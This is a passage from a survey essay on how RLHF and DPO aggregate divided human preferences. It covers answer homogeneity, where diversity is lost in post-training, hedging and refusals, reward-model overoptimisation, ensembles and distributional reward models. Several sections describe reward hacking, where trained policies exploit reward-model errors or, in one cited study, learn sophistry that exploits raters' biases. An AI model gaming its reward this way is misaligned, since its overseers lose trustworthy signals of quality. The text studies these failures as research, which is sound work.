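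Even so, a small γ can matter for long answers, because their total probabilities differ enormously. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally long, but one has an average log-probability per token 0.2 higher. If one point of helpfulness counts as one point of reward, typicality bias multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical answer by about three at β = 0.1, and by about 90,000 at β = 0.01.

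Even among equally correct answers, clear, well-organised text may be both more helpful and more likely under a language model, so α probably reflects some preference for real quality as well as for familiar text.

Typicality bias also shows a limit of pairwise comparisons that would exist even if all raters agreed. A person who sees two jokes may prefer the more familiar one every time and still not want to hear it every day. Raters judge answers one pair at a time, so their choices don't show how much they value variety across many answers.

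Disagreement among raters can make their shared tastes more influential. When raters split evenly between two answers, their differences cancel out in the pooled reward. A slight preference they all share, such as for familiar wording, is then enough to determine which answer the policy gives.

### How alike the answers are

The best-known measurements of repetition are in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 for testing. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with identical answers scoring 1.

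In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers have no proper baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. When they took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. It is unclear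 how much of this excess is peculiar to language models, because neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

They also re-examined the original paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with the critics, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The critics therefore reject the description of two clusters but accept that one metaphor dominates. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how repetitive models usually are.

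Parikh (*The One-Word Census*, 2026) avoids the problem with embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them.

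Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain these favourites. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in such text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Drawing the same answers in proportion to their frequency would have given the top answer an average share of 12%, but Parikh observed 63%.

The census gives strong evidence of repetition but little evidence of whose preferences caused it, because few people have a stake in whether a model names an oak or an elm. Few have a stake in which option a model picks at random, either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. It traces the problem to training after the text-prediction stage.

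### Reward models on answers that divide people

*Artificial Hivemind* also tests more directly what happens when people disagree. The researchers took 15 answers to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models. The scores followed the ratings less closely for answers of similar quality and for answers on which people disagreed most. Language models used as judges showed the same weakness, and a second experiment, in which people chose between pairs of answers, produced the same result.

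Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models handle such cases badly because their training data consists mostly of clearer ones. If two equally popular answers get different scores, optimisation will favour the higher-scoring one for no good reason. This could link disagreement to repetition, because when β is small, a chance difference in reward could lead the model to repeat one answer even though several were equally welcome.

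But the measured drop is hard to interpret. Answers of similar quality have similar average ratings by definition, which leaves little variation for a reward model to predict. An average over 25 people is also less precise when their ratings vary widely. Even a perfect reward model would therefore follow the ratings less closely on these answers. The result fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how large the reward models' own errors are.

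### Where training loses variety

If disagreement in preference data were the main cause of repetition, variety should fall mostly during preference training. Kirk and colleagues found some early evidence of this in 2023, when they showed that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions.

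Later studies attribute the drift partly to preference training and partly to supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems that Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, wrote at each stage of its training. They subtracted the average similarity between poems from 100%, so a higher number means more variety.

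| Stage | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 10.8% |

DPO cut the remaining variety roughly in half, which fits the researchers' argument about raters' tastes. But about 70% of the total drop in variety happened earlier, before the model had learned from any comparisons, so raters' preferences, shared or divided, can't explain that part.

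The training data seems to determine which stage of post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers most. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. One version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate answers from only two other models. In a version trained on broader sources, the sharpest drop came during DPO.

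Karouzos and colleagues also distinguished harmless from harmful narrowing. On some tasks, nearly all the lost variety was wrong answers, while on others most of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike. They also found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty could restore a little of the variety that DPO had removed. This is consistent with the closed-form solution, in which the penalty keeps a policy close to its reference policy, whether the reference is varied or narrow.

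Other researchers trace the sameness back to the model before any fine-tuning. Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the answers that most models give, and that later stages changed little. Parikh also cites two concurrent studies of open models. Fortier and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning reveals and amplifies an existing convergence. Samanta and colleagues describe a model settling on part of a distribution it had already learned from ordinary text.

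Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) report in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that Liu, by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of questions in one test of truthfulness produced answers that all meant the same thing. These are questions of fact, so some of that narrowing is presumably desirable. The studies also measure different things. A model might already use the same favourite words after supervised fine-tuning and still express several views until DPO.

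Some repetition has a much simpler cause in the training data. Models often reuse the same names in fiction, such as Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. A name can spread this way even if no one preferred it to another or disagreed about it.

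### Variety that survives training

A policy that repeats itself may still be able to give other answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers to a request, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by their measure. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes produced this way at 3.01 on average, compared with 1.83 for jokes the models wrote one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a change of prompt reliably increased variety.

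An answer that a minority prefers may still be available on request even if the policy almost never gives it by default, but most users will ask for one answer and get the usual one. The probabilities a model states for different answers also don't measure how many raters prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave for US states were close to how often those states appear in ordinary text. For a contested question, the equivalent would be the mix of views in the model's training text, which can differ greatly from the mix among raters or users.

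Language models can also vary more than people do. Skobelev and colleagues measured this with a collision ratio, the chance that two of a model's answers to a prompt match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

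Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems, whether they started above or below 1. Skobelev and colleagues also proved a general limit. If p is the distribution of people's answers and q the model's, the chances of a match under p and q differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). For example, a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most ten percentage points. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore be about as varied as it is.

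This disproves the idea that language models are bound to be repetitive, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of repetition. The models in these experiments learned from the answers people gave, so their target was the population's mix of answers. RLHF and DPO learn from choices between answers, and their target is a policy that favours high rewards.

A model can also match a population's variety without matching its views. If people split 60–40 on a question and the model splits 40–60, two people's answers will match 52% of the time, and so will two of the model's answers. The collision ratio is a perfect 1, even though the model has swapped the majority and the minority.

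Jo fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on American survey answers. On questions outside the training data, this reduced the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the options are. Making the original model's choices more random, with a single setting for all questions, reduced the distance only to 0.17. Added randomness can't change which option a model ranks first, so excessive certainty was only part of the problem. However, a version that Jo fine-tuned on answers from a game show lost its ability to write creatively.

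### Hedging and refusing

Hedged answers could win comparisons in the same way as medium-length summaries. Suppose that 45% of raters want a model to defend one side of a political question, 45% want it to defend the other, and 10% want it to stay neutral. Raters on each side prefer a neutral answer to one that defends their opponents. If all raters always choose the answer they prefer, the neutral answer beats each one-sided answer by 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy stays neutral 79% of the time, even though neutrality is the first choice of only 10% of raters.

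Without the 10%, each one-sided answer would tie with the neutral one, and the reference policy would determine how often each appeared. Neutral answers also differ in usefulness. One that explains the main positions and the evidence for each helps users more than one that only says the matter is complicated, but either may win against an answer that half the raters oppose.

Refusals are harder to explain by disagreement. Raters on both sides of a political question would probably prefer a balanced answer to no answer, so a refusal should win only if the sampled responses include nothing better. When a request might be dangerous and most raters prefer a refusal, the refusal reflects the majority's caution rather than a compromise. Developers can also produce refusals without any disagreement by instructing raters to prefer the safer answer.

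Evidence on hedging is mixed and doesn't directly concern raters. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" tended to pick "Maybe". But most models in the same benchmark also preferred the option labelled C, whatever it contained, so the preference for "Maybe" may not be a sign of caution.

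Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes. If models had a general tendency to hedge, we would expect the opposite. Both findings could be right if models sound confident about facts and cautious about values, but neither establishes that.

Hedging can also distort measurements of variety. In the experiment on metaphors about time, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. With the lists included, the variety was equivalent to about six metaphors used equally often. Among the answers that chose one metaphor, it was equivalent to only 1.9. A model that lists several options can therefore look more varied than one that chooses, even if it produces the same list every time.

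To test directly whether disagreement causes hedging, researchers could measure how often a model hedges before and after preference training, both on questions that divide raters and on questions that don't. Jiang and colleagues' 25 ratings per answer already show where people disagree about open-ended requests. If hedging rose mainly on the divisive questions, and only after training on comparisons, disagreement would be a likely cause. If it rose similarly on all questions, a more likely cause would be a shared taste for cautious answers or the instructions that raters received.

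## Exploiting the reward where raters disagree

Even a reward model that summarised its raters' choices perfectly would serve some raters better than others. Real reward models also make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards answers whose scores are too high. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. There are good reasons to think that disagreement among raters makes this easier, but there is little direct evidence that trained policies exploit this disagreement.

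### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements, because they would have to check the policy's answers at many points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated it as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

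They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were close to

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b · log d)

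Here a reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and b reflects how strongly errors in the reward reduce that improvement. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a policy at four times the peak's divergence is no better than the initial policy. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could be optimised further before the gain began to fall.

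At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers by learned reward then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real, and more optimisation never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the learned score may keep rising with length after extra length stops helping.

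By the paper's own account, the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, such as when raters may choose an answer that only appears to be right. It also leaves out disagreement, because all the labels come from one gold model with a single preference for each pair.

### What later experiments added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising for a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the amount of data sets the limit, optimising further mostly risks exploiting errors. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely matched the predicted dependence on data, even when about a third of the labels contradicted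 the gold model. But those contradictions were noise around a single reward, with no group of simulated raters consistently preferring something else.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and that the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

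A more accurate reward model can also train a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges of short stories. Their gold model had learned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. Training one judge to reason before its verdict raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with this judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the point in training where it had fallen to 501, a policy trained with the original judge had a rating of 542.

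The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual scale, a fall from 803 to 501 means the gold model would pick the policy's earlier stories over its later ones about 85% of the time. The gold model draws on many readers' votes but outputs only one preference per pair of stories, so the experiment can't show which readers would have liked the later stories less.

There is some evidence on the mismatch that Gao and colleagues left out. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which a policy trained on human preferences learned to exploit biases in how people judge answers. Those biases are mistakes that raters share, but raters who fully understand an answer can still disagree about whether it is good.

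### How reward models score divided pairs

The best evidence on real disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been released only in combined form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5.

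Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

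| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
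| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the text rather than asking the raters. The samples were also small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But errors account for a minority of cases in both datasets, so most of the disagreement is hard to dismiss as carelessness.

Standard reward models did not score these pairs differently from others. The table shows the average gap between the two answers' scores for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings.

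| Raters' judgements of the pair | Average gap in learned score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on strongly divided pairs was 85% as large as on agreed pairs. These are absolute gaps, which count errors in either direction, so errors in the scores make them larger. The gap was 0.86 on ties, where most raters saw no difference, which suggests that error contributes a lot.

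Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in reward could identify the strongly divided pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Six single-score reward models, including two leading ones of the time, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. If anything, the gaps were slightly larger for the divided pairs.

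Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help. It made the reward model less confident about all pairs, but no better at identifying the ones raters disagreed on. On MultiPref's agreed pairs, the average predicted win rate of the favoured answer fell from 79% to 67%. This is probably because the model scores new answers by features such as length and format, which do little to predict whether people will disagree on a particular request.

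Language models used as judges have a similar weakness, which matters as AI feedback replaces some human comparisons. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where human raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and a refusal, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, a consistent preference that a policy can easily exploit.

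### How reward can rise without pleasing more people

An error in the reward does the most damage when the true gap between two answers is small, because it can then decide which answer scores higher. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, β is 0.1, and the reward model's estimate of the gap between them is off by half a point.

If raters split 90–10, the correct reward gap is 2.2. An error of half a point would make it 1.7 or 2.7, and in either case the policy would give the majority's answer almost every time.

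If raters split 50–50, the correct reward gap between the two answers is zero, but the same error makes the policy give one of them 99.3% of the time. The average learned reward rises by about a quarter of a point, even though half the raters still prefer each answer.

The result can be worse when raters split 60–40. The correct reward gap between the two answers is 0.405, so an error of 0.5 against the majority's answer gives the minority's answer the higher reward. The policy then gives the minority's answer 72% of the time. The share of people who get the answer they prefer falls from 50% before training to 46%, even though the learned reward has risen. With a correct reward, that share would have risen to 60%.

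This argument holds if reward models make errors of ordinary size where the correct gap in reward is small. The errors need not be larger on answers that divide raters. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the answers whose scores are too high. A policy can change length, format and tone in almost every answer, so there are many chances for optimisation to favour overscored answers on matters that divide people.

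Errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a 300-word answer to a 150-word one. A reward model may learn that longer is better and score a 1,000-word answer even higher, though none of the raters wants one. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Disagreement may therefore explain the long answers, but these findings come from separate studies, and shared errors about length could produce the same result.

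None of the studies described here had several people judge a policy's answers before and after training, which would show directly whether people disagree more about the later answers. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models and judges but trained no policy. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training on noisy preferences, sorts MultiPref's pairs into unanimous, divided and tied groups for evaluation. However, it scores existing answers, so it can't show what kind of answer a trained policy would write.

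*RE-PO* (2025) comes closer, because it trained policies on the choices of MultiPref's 227 raters and gave each rater a reliability weight. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 36.7% to 41.1%. The benchmark doesn't measure which raters liked the new answers. A reliability weight could also reduce the influence of a careful rater with unusual preferences.

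### What an ensemble of reward models can detect

A common defence against overoptimisation is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which their scores differ. This works best when the uncertainty comes from scarce data, because models trained on few comparisons of some kind of answer will often score it differently. The defence can miss a real split among raters, because all the models can learn the same compromise score.

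In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They then tried two cautious rewards. One used the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a penalty proportional to the variance among them.

With best-of-n sampling, both cautious rewards eliminated overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without making the policy noticeably worse. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which made the final policy clearly worse.

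These results also held when Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. But random flips are easier to handle than a real split, because they don't introduce a second group of raters with a different order. For every pair, each label still has a 75% chance of matching the gold model's ranking, so a reward model can recover the gold order with enough data.

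Flipped labels made the five models disagree more, so disagreement within an ensemble may partly reflect disagreement among raters when data is limited. This signal weakens as the data grows. Suppose each model learned from its own 100 comparisons of two answers that split raters 60–40. The fitted reward gaps between the answers would scatter around 0.405 with a standard deviation of about 0.20. With 10,000 comparisons each, the standard deviation would be 0.02, although the raters would be just as divided.

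*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tries to measure both kinds of uncertainty with one model, and tests it on reversed labels and unfamiliar topics. Reversed labels imitate inconsistency, but again they don't imitate a group with its own consistent preferences.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved the more general result that the scores of several judges can never reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates a certain kind of answer by one point. The scores would be the same if those answers really were one point better and the judges were right. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

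The proof also applies to a minority whose preferences the pooled reward misrepresents. For that group, the difference between the pooled score and its own valuation is an error that every model fitted to the pooled labels repeats. Because the models share this error, averaging them doesn't reduce it, and it doesn't make their scores differ.

Partly shared errors also make an ensemble less useful than its size suggests. If J judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce error as much as

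J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four of their judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

They also had five judges select answers to school mathematics problems. The ensemble's scores overstated quality far less than those of single judges, but the share of correct selections rose by only 2.8 percentage points. The answers came from a weak model that was right about 3% of the time, so there were few correct ones to find. Mathematics problems also have right answers, so the test provides no evidence about divided raters.

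An ensemble of reward models can represent a split among raters if developers train it to. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits the models so that the share of them preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. Two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always picks a winner could. The models' disagreement reflects the raters' disagreement only because the training data recorded how people voted.

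### Learning how much opinions vary

Distributional preference learning tries to detect disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it as a response to the hidden context that makes an ordinary reward follow the Borda count. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

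Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have any shape, including two separate peaks.

Suppose one answer's mean score is a point higher than another's. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the better one wins 92% of the time. If the better one's standard deviation rises to 3, it wins only 63% of the time. A single win rate can't distinguish a disputed answer from one that is only slightly better, but comparisons with many other answers can, because a disputed answer loses to weak answers and beats strong ones surprisingly often.

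The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's mixed comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, hiding from the model which standard applied to each comparison. Both versions detected the conflict. In the normal version, the average score explained 89% of the variation in value when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when they were all about harmlessness, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

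They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. For each prompt, they compared the rewards of a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the harmful answer got the higher reward. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, given two answers to an ordinary prompt, the one people judged more helpful got the higher reward.

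| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average value | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

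The risk-averse versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the value it has a 99% chance of exceeding. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate, from 25.1% for the standard model to 13.4% for the categorical one, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came entirely from scoring by the 1st percentile. When the distributional models scored answers by their average value instead, they ranked harmful answers first more often than the standard model did.

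These figures describe reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the risk-averse scores, so the test doesn't show how often a trained assistant would comply with such requests, or whether the assistant would find new errors to exploit. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which is a cleaner split than most differences between people.

The method did much less well on disagreement between real raters. Zhang and colleagues tested the normal version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where it scored 0.55 and 0.57 at identifying strongly divided pairs, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref it also predicted only 53.3% of raters' preferences, against 66.3% for an ordinary reward model. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strong each preference was, matched the ordinary model's accuracy and raised the detection scores to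 0.62 and 0.58. A categorical model reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Despite these improvements, a penalty based on such predictions would still fall on many answers that people agree about.

### When objectors get a veto

Penalising disputed answers gives people who object to an answer more influence than people who want it. The table shows how the two risk-averse scores would rank some simple cases if the reward model had learned everyone's values exactly.

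| Answer | Average value | 1st percentile | 1st percentile of a normal distribution with the same mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 to 95% of people, 0 to the rest | 9.5 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Worth 5 to everyone | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Pell Grant information: worth −1 to 80%, 10 to the rest | 1.2 | −1 | −9.0 |
| No Pell Grant information: worth 0 to everyone | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

In the first two rows, 5% of people are enough to replace an answer that nearly everyone loves with one that nobody minds. The choice of percentile determines how large a group must be to block an answer this way. With the 1st percentile, the group must exceed 1% of the population. With the 10th, the 5% would be too small.

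A risk-averse reward helps a minority that wants to prevent an answer, but the Pell Grant rows show that it can hurt a minority that needs an answer others would rather skip. Leaving the information out ranks higher under both risk-averse scores, although including it has the higher average value and matters most to the poorer students. The normal version scores the information at −9.0, far below the −1 it is worth to the people who like it least, because it treats the spread of values as risk. The poorer students' strong need for the information widens that spread and so lowers the score.

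A veto makes sense when an answer could do serious harm, because refusing a dangerous request usually does much less harm than fulfilling it. Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were about other things. A penalty applied to all requests would mostly affect length, format and taste, where one rater's objection matters no more than another's preference for the answer. Applying the penalty only where harm is possible would be safer, although raters also disagree about which requests those are.

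*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes reducing a reward when either models or raters disagree about it. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic raters. It assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where raters disagree, which is plausible if they disagree because a question is hard to judge. But when 60% of people sincerely want one answer and 40% another, the reward may record the split correctly, leaving no error for the penalty to correct.

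Developers can also train the policy less on disputed comparisons instead of penalising disputed answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes smaller changes to the policy when reliable raters disagree about a pair. This gives objectors no veto, but the policy stays closer to its reference policy on those questions, so the model's habits from before preference training have more influence.

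*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the conflicting rewards separate and trains a policy to cover the best actions under each, in proportion to that reward's weight. In the poem example, with one reward for each group, such a policy would be frank 60% of the time and encouraging 40%. The paper's tests used artificial reward functions and noisy judges of mathematics answers. Covering several rewards hedges against a wrong judge in mathematics, but neither group's reward is wrong in the poem example, where the weights set how often each group gets the answer it wants.

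## Whether more comparisons or more raters would help

More comparisons make a fitted reward more precise, and more representative raters make it better reflect the intended population. Neither changes the rule that turns choices into scores, so with both, the reward could still rank answers by Borda count and not account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

### Three sources of error

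Suppose a developer wants the reward to match users' average utility. The fitted reward can miss this target because there are too few comparisons, because the raters differ from the users, or because the pooling rule gives the wrong result even with unlimited comparisons from representative raters.

The Pell Grant example shows how these errors add up. Including the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%, and raters choose with k = 1. Suppose also that only 10% of raters come from poorer families and the developer collects 100 comparisons.

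| Basis of the reward | Reward for including the information | Source of the new error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' average utility | +1.20 | – | – |
| Unlimited comparisons, representative raters | −0.34 | Pooling rule | Learning who made each choice, or how much they care |
| Unlimited comparisons, actual raters | −0.65 | Unrepresentative raters | Recruiting or weighting raters to match users |
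| 100 comparisons, actual raters | −0.65 ± 0.21 | Too few comparisons | More comparisons |

With 10,000 comparisons, the chance variation would shrink to ±0.02. Matching the raters to the users would bring the reward back to −0.34. The pooling rule causes the remaining gap of 1.54 points, which gives the reward the wrong sign.

More data can even make the wrong ranking more certain. If representative raters make 100 comparisons, there is about a 3% chance that they prefer the information in more than half of them. With 1,000 comparisons, this practically never happens.

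When raters disagree mainly because of lapses in attention, the pooled ranking is probably close to correct, and the other two errors matter more than the pooling error. More comparisons also let a developer optimise further before errors in the reward outweigh the gains.

### Why unlimited comparisons cannot reveal average utility

Consider two populations of students who always pick the answer they value more.

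| Population | Value of the information to 80% | Value to 20% | Vote | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +10 | 80–20 against | +1.2 |
| Second | −1 | +1 | 80–20 against | −0.6 |

The first population is better off with the information and the second without it, but their comparisons are identical. Any method that uses only the comparisons must rank the answers the same way for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

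Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result with a similar pair of populations. Half the people in each population prefer one answer and half prefer the other, but the answer with the higher average utility differs between the populations. No method that always produces the same ranking from the same data can rank the answers correctly for both populations, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

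The proof assumes that raters never pick the answer they value less. If they sometimes do, their choices reveal more. With k = 1, raters would choose the information in 41.5% of comparisons in the first population and 36.1% in the second, so enough data would distinguish the two. But a third population, in which every student values the information at −0.34, would also choose it 41.5% of the time, even though the average utility in the first population is +1.2.

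Shirali and colleagues proved that raters' hesitation doesn't, in general, make it possible to reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. No method can do this if there are at least two answers and two rater types, and the chance of choosing an answer varies smoothly with its value. This extends a proof by Procaccia and colleagues for the Bradley-Terry model.

One version of the argument involves adding indifferent people to a population. If the original members' preferences become 100 times as strong, but those members make up only 1% of the enlarged population, average utility stays the same while 99% of the choices become coin tosses. Repeating this step brings any population's data as close to coin tosses as one likes, whichever answer has the highest average utility. No fixed number of comparisons is therefore enough to identify that answer for every population.

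### A loss that no method can avoid

The dilution argument needs a few people with extremely strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues rule these out by limiting every value to between 0 and 1, and still find a loss that no method can avoid. If each person provides one comparison, the worst-case distortion of any method is at least

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what the policy delivers. The bound is about 1.1 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5.0 at k = 10.

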